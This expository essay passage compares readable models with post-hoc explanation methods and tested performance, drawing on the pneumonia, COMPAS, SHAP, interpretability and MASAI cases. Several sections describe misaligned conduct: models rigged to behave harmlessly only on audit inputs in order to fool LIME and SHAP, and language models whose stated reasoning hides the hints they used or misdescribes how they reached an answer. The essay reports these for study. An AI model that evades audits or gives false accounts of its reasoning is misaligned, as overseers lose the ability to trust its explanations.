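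According to a talk abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the program learned the rule one night and the team asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

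The rule was therefore accurate for patients who received that care, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that made it accurate. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) had already pointed out, in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, that the database covered only people in hospital, so relying on any model trained on it meant assuming that patients with a low death rate there would do equally well at home.

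The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The team could have removed asthma from the inputs, but it could not tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, so the networks would recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

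Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model on the same 14,199 patients, and its graph for asthma again showed a lower risk for patients who had it. A doctor can set the graph to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. The developers centre each graph on zero across the training patients, so setting one to zero does not raise or lower the predictions overall.

In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients sought care earlier or received more of it. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the data contained no values in that range. The hospital database had recorded every normal heart rate as zero, the same code it used for a missing one.

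Developers can easily edit a graph, but the right height is hard to choose because the database contained no asthmatic patients whom doctors had treated at home. The new value has to come from a doctor's judgement or from other data. Deleting the asthma column and retraining might not work, because the model could learn part of the same pattern from wheezing or another related input. Caruana and colleagues warn that graphs can change when developers add or remove inputs.

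A readable model also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a fault. The Pittsburgh team had readable models of the same patients but did not recognize the problems with lung disease and chest pain. People spotted the asthma rule because it contradicted something every doctor knew.

Whether the rule is a fault depends on the model's purpose. In lecture slides, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model correct for an insurance company, which wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care. Only a hospital that uses the model to choose care has to repair it.

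### COMPAS and its secret formula

American courts use COMPAS to inform decisions about bail and parole. It calculates a person's risk of arrest from more than 130 factors, and its developer keeps the formula as a trade secret. Rudin says that experts designed the formula by hand, without machine learning, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it.

Because the formula for COMPAS is secret, even basic facts about it are hard to settle. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica accused it of racial bias, based partly on a statistical model that its reporters had fitted to the scores, with race as one of the inputs. Rudin objects that an approximation can use race even if the original does not, because race is correlated with age and criminal history. She thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through these correlations, but she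 cannot prove it without the formula. Her objection does not affect ProPublica's other main finding, that among defendants who were not arrested again, Black people were nearly twice as likely as White people to have had a higher-risk score.

COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Typing errors are also likely with 130 factors. If court staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. A defendant who cannot see the calculation will struggle to show that a mistake mattered.

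Rudin reports that the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms on the Broward County data. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid similarly found in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) that COMPAS was correct for roughly 65% of defendants in the county, while a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions was correct for roughly 67%. These results are a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but a weaker one for using the rule list, which is also wrong for about a third of people and predicts arrests instead of crimes.

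The advantage of the list is that people can argue with it. It predicts an arrest for every man aged 18 to 20, including those with no criminal record. A defence lawyer could object to that rule in court, but might never find out if COMPAS contained a similar one.

Companies have little reason to offer such a list, because they could hardly charge for each use of three published rules. Rudin therefore suggests forbidding opaque models in some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable one exists. A milder version would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task.

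Defenders of secrecy say people would game a published formula. Rudin replies that a good measure should reward real improvement, so that raising a credit score makes someone a better borrower. That reply holds when people raise their scores by paying off debts, but not when the formula uses proxies they can raise without becoming more likely to repay.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

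Many developers believe that models people can read are less accurate. Steimers and Schneider recommend simple models on safety grounds, but add that simplicity often makes correct results less likely. Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, at least for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure. She criticizes a widely seen graph from DARPA, the American military research agency, in which more accurate methods are harder to explain. The graph was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

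Caruana and colleagues compared readable and opaque models for predicting deaths from pneumonia and for predicting which of about 100,000 patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Method | Can people read it? | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
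| Random forest (many decision trees) | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (trees trained in sequence) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive model with pairs performed best on the first task and almost matched the best model on the second. Logistic regression was about 0.03 behind on readmission, so the choice of readable model mattered. The table is weaker evidence because it includes no neural network and some of the researchers had developed the additive method. Rudin herself warns that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the methods they compare them with.

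Other comparisons had similar results. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest and asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and her team won a prize with one. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off.

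Newer opaque models may weaken the case for readable models on small datasets. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann et al., 2025) introduced TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. On datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN beat every earlier method tested by a wide margin. But the scale used for this comparison stretches the gap between the best and worst methods on each dataset, so the gain in any one application could be small.

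A small gain in predictive performance can still matter. When Cooper and colleagues used each of their eight models to pick out the patients most likely to survive, the death rates among those patients differed by less than one percentage point between models, but the test was too small to show that the models performed equally well. The researchers calculated that they would need between 27,419 and 2.6 million patients to show that another model differed from logistic regression. If the models were applied to 900,000 patients a year, and the 30% that one model chose as safest had a death rate 0.2 percentage points lower than the 30% chosen by another, the difference would be 540 deaths a year. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (2005), by several members of the same team, argues that developers should seek the highest predictive performance they can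 get.

Rudin's answer is partly that people who can read a model can improve the data. She worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, different methods differed in performance by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the records and retraining the model.

Rudin also expects, on theoretical grounds, that accurate and simple models often exist. When data are limited, many different models may perform almost equally well. She calls this group the *Rashomon set*, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If the set is large and varied enough, it probably includes a model that people can read.

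Rudin presents this as an argument about probability. It does not prove that a readable model exists for a given task, and finding one can require a lot of computing and expert help. But Rudin and David Carlson complain in *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) that most people who use machine learning never try to find one.

Models that are equally accurate overall may still disagree about individuals. Cooper and colleagues had five of their models each choose the half of the patients most likely to survive. Of the patients chosen by at least one model, 99 died. Of those 99, 50 had been chosen by only one model and 14 by all five. Rudin regards this variety as an advantage, since experts can choose the model that makes the most sense to them. It also means that a patient's or defendant's outcome may depend on which of several equally good models somebody happened to choose.

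### When a readable model has thousands of terms

The rule-learning program that exposed the asthma pattern produced models with 204 rules on average and as many as 427. When rules gave conflicting predictions for a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the prediction with the higher total. The asthma rule was easy to understand by itself, but working out its effect on a particular patient's prediction meant checking all the other rules.

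Caruana and colleagues' readmission model has 4,456 terms. At one minute for each term's graph, a doctor would need 74 hours to read them all, compared with about an hour for the pneumonia model. Caruana and colleagues suggest sorting the terms for each patient, starting with those that raise the risk most, and say that usually fewer than 100 terms matter for any one person. For one patient with a 93% risk of readmission, the top four terms all counted earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year.

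Sorting makes each prediction easier to follow, but it would be a poor way to find another error like the asthma rule. A term that wrongly lowers a patient's predicted risk comes at the bottom of the list, and a doctor who reads only the top six terms won't see it. Someone still has to examine the whole model before the hospital uses it. If the model had thousands of terms, that person would probably look only at the most influential ones and might miss a mistake that affects a small group of patients.

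Some large models make decisions that can be explained both briefly and completely. Rudin describes a lending model that refuses a loan if any of several conditions holds, such as having four or more bad debts. Even if the model has hundreds of conditions, a rejected applicant needs to see only the one she met, because it was enough on its own to refuse the loan. This helps the applicant more than the bank's auditor, who would still have to read every condition.

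### Images, speech and language

Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to data in tables. She accepts that the choice of method makes a large difference for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or sound recordings. A rule about the brightness of a single pixel would mean nothing to a reader.

Rudin proposes a different kind of readable model for images, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. For example, it might identify a clay-coloured sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows it has seen. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones researchers derived them from. Readers can see which parts the network matched, and those matches determine its answer. But the network also learns what counts as a resemblance, and people cannot easily read that part.

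Language models are harder still to make readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to do so by removing most of a model's internal connections. In an ordinary model, nearly every learned number, or weight, affects the output. The researchers forced most of the weights to zero during training, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connections, that could perform it.

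The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting code. The one for quotation marks needed only nine connections. One part detects the opening mark, another records whether the mark is single or double, and a third copies that information to the end of the text. The model could still do the task when the researchers froze everything outside a circuit at its average value, but it did much worse when they disabled only the circuit.

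Reading a circuit also helped the researchers predict a mistake. One model kept track of nested lists by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers realized that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail on longer lists. Long lists also caused ordinary models of similar ability to fail.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extended this approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

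Making models readable greatly reduces their capability. For a model of a given size, removing more connections makes it easier to read but worse at predicting text. Larger models improve on both measures, but Gao and colleagues have not found a way to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while commercial chatbots have many billions. They describe sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also fully interpreted only three circuits, which they chose because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

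Gao and colleagues therefore suggest another use for sparse models. In early experiments, they trained one alongside an ordinary model and linked the two at each layer, so that people could study the sparse model to learn how the ordinary one works. The sparse model would then approximate an opaque model, and people would have to check its faithfulness as they would for any other explanation.

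## The case for explaining opaque models

Banks, hospitals and software companies already use models that nobody can read, and the readable language models built so far are far too weak to replace commercial ones. Supporters of post-hoc explanation therefore want methods that work on opaque models as they are. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) adds that a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs will also work on models nobody has invented yet, and lets people compare very different kinds of models.

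To catch the hospital model's mistake about a patient on steroids, the nurse only needed to know how the network had treated that patient, not how it worked in general. Rudin objects that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that it usually will be, and ask only for *local fidelity*, meaning that the explanation matches the model's behaviour for cases close to the one being explained.

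### Fitting a simple model around one case

Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), fits a simple model to the opaque one in the neighbourhood of a single case. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts messages from internet discussion groups into "Christianity" and "atheism". It was right about 94% of the messages the researchers had set aside for testing. LIME explains its verdict on one message in four steps:

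1. It makes thousands of copies of the message and deletes a random selection of words from each.
2. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the predicted probability of "atheism".
3. It gives each copy a weight of e^(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the copy's distance from the original message and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. It fits a weighted linear model to the probabilities, using only a handful of words. Each word's coefficient estimates how much its presence raises or lowers the probability.

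For one message, the words with large coefficients included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test messages came from the same collection and had the same pattern, so measuring accuracy on them did not reveal the problem.

LIME can explain a prediction only in terms of the features chosen for the explanation. A list of image patches, for example, cannot show that a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint. A straight-line fit will also be poor if the model's behaviour changes sharply close to the case, though LIME can measure and report how well the fit reproduces the model's outputs. Because LIME alters the copies at random, two runs can produce different explanations of the same prediction. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns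 users not to overlook this and other sources of uncertainty in LIME.

### Sharing out a prediction among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, a method for explaining predictions that draws on game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a team's winnings according to what each member contributes. SHAP treats a model's inputs as the team and its prediction as the winnings.

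Suppose that a bank's model predicts a 10% risk of default for an applicant about whom it knows nothing. The prediction is 20% if it knows only her income, 14% if it knows only her postcode, and 30% if it knows both. SHAP has to divide the rise of 20 points between the two inputs. It adds them in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Points from income | Points from postcode |
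|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 10 |
| Postcode first | 16 | 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

Income alone would add 10 points, and postcode alone would add 4. Another 6 points arise only when the model has both inputs. SHAP splits those 6 points equally, so income gets 13 points and postcode gets 7.

Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only way to divide credit for a prediction among a model's inputs that has three properties. The credits must add up to the prediction, and an absent input must get nothing. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its credit must not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three properties.

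The calculation requires a prediction for every combination of known and unknown inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so programs estimate the values from a sample. The model also cannot run with a blank postcode, so SHAP fills in other people's postcodes and averages the predictions, usually assuming that the inputs are independent. Some of those predictions therefore give a poor applicant a postcode from the city's most expensive streets, and the model's predictions for such unlikely people affect the credit that each input gets.

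### The smallest change that would alter the decision

A refused loan applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to the decision than about what would have got her the loan, which a *counterfactual explanation* describes. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give such explanations three aims: to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one in future.

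A program finds a counterfactual by searching altered versions of the application for the one that differs least from the original but gets the other decision. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a risk above 20%. The search might find that the applicant would have qualified with an income of £34,000 instead of £30,000. Anyone with access to the model can check this by submitting the altered application, and the bank does not have to disclose its formula.

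There are usually many such changes, and the best one to report depends on what the applicant wants to do. Perhaps she would also have qualified with a smaller debt, or with the same income and debt at an address across the river. The debt would be most useful to her for a new application, and the address for a complaint. A bank could truthfully report only the income and omit the address, the fact most likely to embarrass it. The counterfactual also describes only the present model, so the bank might still refuse her once she has earned the extra £4,000.

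### Looking inside language models

Language models need other methods, partly because a prompt can contain thousands of words and the output is text rather than a single number. The easiest method is to read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A model can use this text as working memory, for example to record partial results in a long calculation. Developers also monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

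Other researchers study the numbers inside the network, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*. At each layer, a language model represents its current state as a list of several thousand numbers, its *activations*. A single number rarely corresponds to one concept, because networks store many more concepts than they have numbers. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a small second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a dictionary of perhaps a hundred thousand *features*, each a fixed pattern of activations, and rebuilds each state by adding up only a few of them. Researchers then label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active, and test the label by strengthening or removing the feature and watching how the output changes.

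These dictionaries have had mixed results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) used them to detect properties of text and found no consistent advantage over simpler classifiers that work directly on the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that a few extremely large activations distort the dictionaries. Working out which features caused an output is also difficult. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) removed features one at a time for 100 sentences and compared the effects with the features' SHAP values. Values calculated for each sentence predicted the direction of the effects better than averaged values. They also seemed better at identifying the most important features, but this advantage disappeared when the comparison included only features active in the sentence.

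*Circuit tracing* follows the path from a prompt to an answer. Researchers replace certain blocks of the network with *transcoders*, which imitate what each block does but use a small number of features. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that also process images, describes the remaining steps. The researchers run one prompt and freeze everything that would make the network respond nonlinearly. Each feature's input is then exactly the sum of the contributions from earlier features, so they can graph these contributions, delete the negligible links, and ask human experts to work out the circuit from the rest. The experts' step is laborious, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) aims to reduce that labour by grouping related features automatically.

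In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the columns and carrying the one.

A circuit describes how a model processes one prompt, and researchers derive it from a modified copy of the model. The circuit is faithful to the original model only to the extent that the transcoders imitate the original blocks, so researchers still have to change the real model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

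### Words a model has not written

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) presents a method for reading a model's activations, called the *Jacobian lens*. Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic and mainly studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method measures how a small change in the activations at a given layer would change the model's chance of producing each word, either immediately or later in the text, and averages these effects over a thousand prompts. This gives a pattern of activations for each word. When that pattern is strong, the model is generally more disposed to use the word at some point.

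At any point in the model's processing, the lens can produce a ranked list of words, which may appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appears in the list partway through, and the model answers 8. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model answered 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency, which suggests that several parts of the network use the same pattern.

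Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these patterns matter more than the rest of the activations. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced the pattern for its choice with the pattern for another item. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. They then split a fuller representation of each item into the part that the lens could express and the remainder. The first part made up only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

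The group calls these patterns together a workspace, after a theory of consciousness, but the lens can be useful whether or not the comparison holds. Much of the model's work happens outside these patterns, which matters more for explanation. They never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations. When the researchers suppressed the strongest ones throughout a text, the model could hardly do any multi-step reasoning, but it still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another test, they gave it a Spanish passage and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then called the language French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in Spanish when asked, although someone relying on the lens alone would have expected French.

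The outside comments Anthropic invited on the paper appear in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Neel Nanda, who leads similar research at Google DeepMind, repeated the main experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, with similar results. He expects the lens to be useful for suggesting hypotheses, but also expects many false positives and would not be surprised if it failed to help in any given investigation, though he says almost no existing technique does better. The lens also covers only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Other researchers already use it, for example to compare a chatbot's character across languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), and Anthropic uses it in audits for hidden objectives.

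### Explanations that do not depend on the model

An explanation can look right and still have little to do with the model. For image classifiers, the usual explanation is a *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. People tend to conclude that the network recognized a bird in a photograph if the map outlines it, even though a program that only traces edges would produce a similar outline without any access to the network.

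In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) proposed testing saliency maps by replacing a network's weights, which contain everything it has learned, with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and drawing the maps again. A map that hardly changes cannot describe what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives an example, a method whose map still showed the structure of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomized.

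Later work made the results for individual methods less certain. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that don't modify the standard gradient calculation do respond to randomization. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. If a photograph contains one large object, a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of that object. The paper therefore used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation, which had done badly in the original test, highlighted the correct object and passed. A method may therefore fail because of the test images, and passing shows only that the map depends on the network's weights, not that it identifies the right pixels.

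Someone may also make an explanation misleading on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminate but appear harmless. LIME and SHAP both test a model on altered records, many of which describe people who could hardly exist, so a second model can learn to tell altered records from real ones. Slack and colleagues used such a model to switch their system between two rules. The system based its decision on race for real defendants in the COMPAS data and on a harmless input for altered records. LIME and SHAP were therefore applied mostly to the harmless behaviour, and their explanations reflected it.

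Researchers have proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025). An auditor could also take real records and change only the defendant's race. The altered records would still resemble those of ordinary people, so the switch would have trouble recognizing them as tests. The attack requires deliberate fraud, which is probably rare, but it shows that a clean explanation is weak evidence in a company's favour when the company built the model and knows which method the auditor will use.

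### Disagreement and the impossibility theorem

Explanations made in good faith can also contradict one another. In the loan example, SHAP gave income 13 points and postcode 7. We could instead remove one input at a time from the full application. The applicant's risk falls from 30% to 14% without her income and to 20% without her postcode, which gives income 16 points and postcode 10. A third option is a LIME-style fit, in which each missing input halves a record's weight.

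| Method | Income | Postcode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Removing one input at a time | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Weighted linear fit | 14 | 8 | 22 |

These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. People confuse them often enough that *IDP-PGFE* (2022), which uses SHAP to interpret a model in physics, warns readers that a Shapley value is not the change in the prediction when you remove an input. All three methods rank income first here. With more inputs and stronger interactions, they can produce different rankings, and a bank could then choose the one it preferred.

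A more serious problem is that people often use these scores to judge how changing an input would change the prediction, which the scores don't measure. For a model with only one input, the Shapley value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two banks use models whose only input is income, and both predict a 20% risk for this applicant and a 15% risk on average. Income gets 5 points in both models. But as income rises from her present level, the predicted risk could fall in one model and rise in the other, so she can't tell from the score whether a higher income would lower her predicted risk.

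Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem affects all methods with two properties, including SHAP. The credits must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and if a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's credit must depend only on that input's effect. Suppose a user has only the credits to tell two kinds of behaviour apart, such as a prediction that rises with income and one that falls. Whatever rule she uses, her guaranteed rate of correct alarms is no higher than the rate of false alarms she has to allow for, which is no better than she could guarantee by tossing a coin.

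The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the applicant but get the same score, because their predictions for people quite unlike her offset this difference. The proof works only if the class of possible models is flexible enough to include such pairs. This is true of neural networks of reasonable size but not of linear models.

The result concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested ordinarily trained networks on eight standard datasets. They moved one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded how the output changed. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at identifying which inputs the output was sensitive to. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did better on simple tabular data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, although the researchers treated each pixel as a separate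 input, which is a harsh test of maps that people read as whole shapes.

Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain entry requirements had no effect on patients' survival, but the theorem shows that such values don't justify that conclusion.

Researchers have since worked out when SHAP does carry information. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that the ten Shapley values of a model with ten inputs depend on 1,023 unknown averages, so they leave most of the model's behaviour undetermined. How much they reveal depends on what else we know about the model. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that the values are informative if someone can guarantee that they stay nearly constant for similar people. Users rarely have such a guarantee, so the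 paper recommends looking at the values for many similar cases together, though even that can mislead if the model's inputs interact. *VARSHAP* (2025) instead replaces SHAP with a measure that depends only on the model's behaviour near the case.

These replies narrow the theorem without overturning it. Correlated inputs cause a separate difficulty. Suppose income and monthly spending rise and fall together, so a bank can train two equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on spending. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that no method of ranking inputs can then be faithful to each model while also giving the same ranking for both and always placing one of the two inputs above the other. Averaging the scores over many models makes the ranking stable, but only by treating income and spending as tied. The tie is a sensible summary of what the data support, but it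 is less useful to an applicant refused by one particular model.

### How faithful is stated reasoning?

The example of adding 36 and 59 shows that a model's account of its own work can be fluent, plausible and false. To measure how often this happens, researchers usually ask a question, then ask it again with a hint suggesting an answer, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, the hint presumably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models in a 2025 experiment of this kind disclosed their use of hints less than 20% of the time.

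*Lie to Me* (2026) tested a range of newer models and found much higher rates of faithful reasoning, but the rates depended on the grading method. Another language model judged 69.7% of the reasoning faithful, while an automatic procedure based partly on keywords classified 82.6% as faithful. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points on hints that appealed to the tested model's tendency to agree with users. Faithfulness also varied widely between models and was lower for hints that applied social pressure than for hints that invited the model to break a rule.

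The same paper compared models' reasoning with their final answers. By a rough keyword count, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Two other models mentioned it in about 98% of their chains of thought and 3% to 5% of their answers. A company that shows customers only the answers therefore withholds the more informative text.

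Hints test only whether the reasoning leaves something out. Other tests check whether the answer depends on the reasoning, for example by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work. Models sometimes keep writing long after their answer is fixed, so the later steps don't explain it. Reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, so it is a better guide to how the model handles difficult tasks than easy ones.

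A third kind of test checks whether a model's stated reason affects its output. If the stated reason for rating a patient as urgent is chest pain, researchers can delete the chest pain and see whether the rating drops. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests also using such tests in training, to reward models whose stated reasons match their behaviour. This could help, but it would also turn a measure of faithfulness into a training target. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It compared tests that alter the written reasoning with tests that remove the relevant knowledge from the model's weights, and found that the two are related but asymmetric, so a model that improves on one may not improve equally on the other.

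OpenAI said in September 2026 that stated reasoning had become less informative in its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than in earlier ones.

### Explanations for a stated purpose

Defenders of post-hoc explanation reply that an explanation only has to be good enough for a particular job, not a complete account of the model, and that some jobs don't require much. Debugging is the easiest to defend. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers were closely related to the diagnosis. A developer who saw the ID number in a list of influential inputs would notice the problem at once, even if the rest of the list was unreliable. She could remove the column and retrain the model, and if the explanation was wrong, she would lose only an afternoon's work. Nanda similarly defends the Jacobian lens as a source of ideas that an investigator then has to check.

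Counterfactuals suit a person who wants to contest a decision or change the next one, because each one is a claim about the model that somebody can check. A doctor deciding whether to trust a single prediction needs more than a checkable claim, because the explanation must be right about that patient and she has no time to test it. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help people in her position.

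Explanations are least suitable for proving that a fault is absent. An explanation that attributes much of a model's output to race is a good reason to investigate the model, but even many explanations without any mention of race do not prove that it has no effect, since the method may have missed the effect or the developer may have hidden it. The same applies to a chain of thought that contains nothing suspicious.

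Bilodeau and colleagues agree that users should start from a precise purpose, but conclude that users who have one can often test the model directly instead of relying on an explanation method. The bank can learn whether a higher income would help an applicant by running her application with a series of higher incomes. A researcher can learn whether a network that reads X-rays depends on a hospital's watermark by changing the watermark and comparing the results. Direct testing takes more computing than producing a single set of scores, and it works only for questions that somebody has thought to ask. Methods such as LIME still have an advantage when nobody knows what to look for, as with the word "Posting".

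Even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only the model. It would help a reader see that readmission was the wrong thing for the hospital to predict only if the reader noticed that the important inputs, such as distance to the hospital, made more sense as predictors of readmission than of illness.

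## The case for relying on tested performance

A hospital can measure whether patients do better when doctors use a model. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine needs this kind of evidence more than explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain.

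Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed the theory was wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. The researchers stopped the trial early because those people were developing cancer and dying at a higher rate than the control group.

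London, like Caruana, sees no bias in the pneumonia model's low scores for asthma patients unless a hospital uses the model to choose their care. He thinks developers should state which decisions they have tested a model for, and hospitals should keep to those uses, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He worries that a readable model may even encourage misuse, because people mistake its correlations for causes.

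Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They think explanation methods are too unreliable to guide decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation is a more direct route to safety. The philosopher Maya Krishnan adds that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as fairness or justified trust, which they may be able to get in other ways. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the general position "reliabilism".

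Comparing models with drugs sets a high standard for testing. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of clinical trials fail there, after passing every earlier test. A hospital that adopts a model because it predicted well on old records is relying on the equivalent of one of those earlier tests.

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence that an opaque system can pass a demanding test comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, according to Lund University, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, without explaining why it had marked them.

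*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the trial's three main analyses. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reports that they found cancer in 338 women in total, compared with 262 in the standard-reading group.

Radiologists could find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening does not detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8%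 without, and in both groups 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result.

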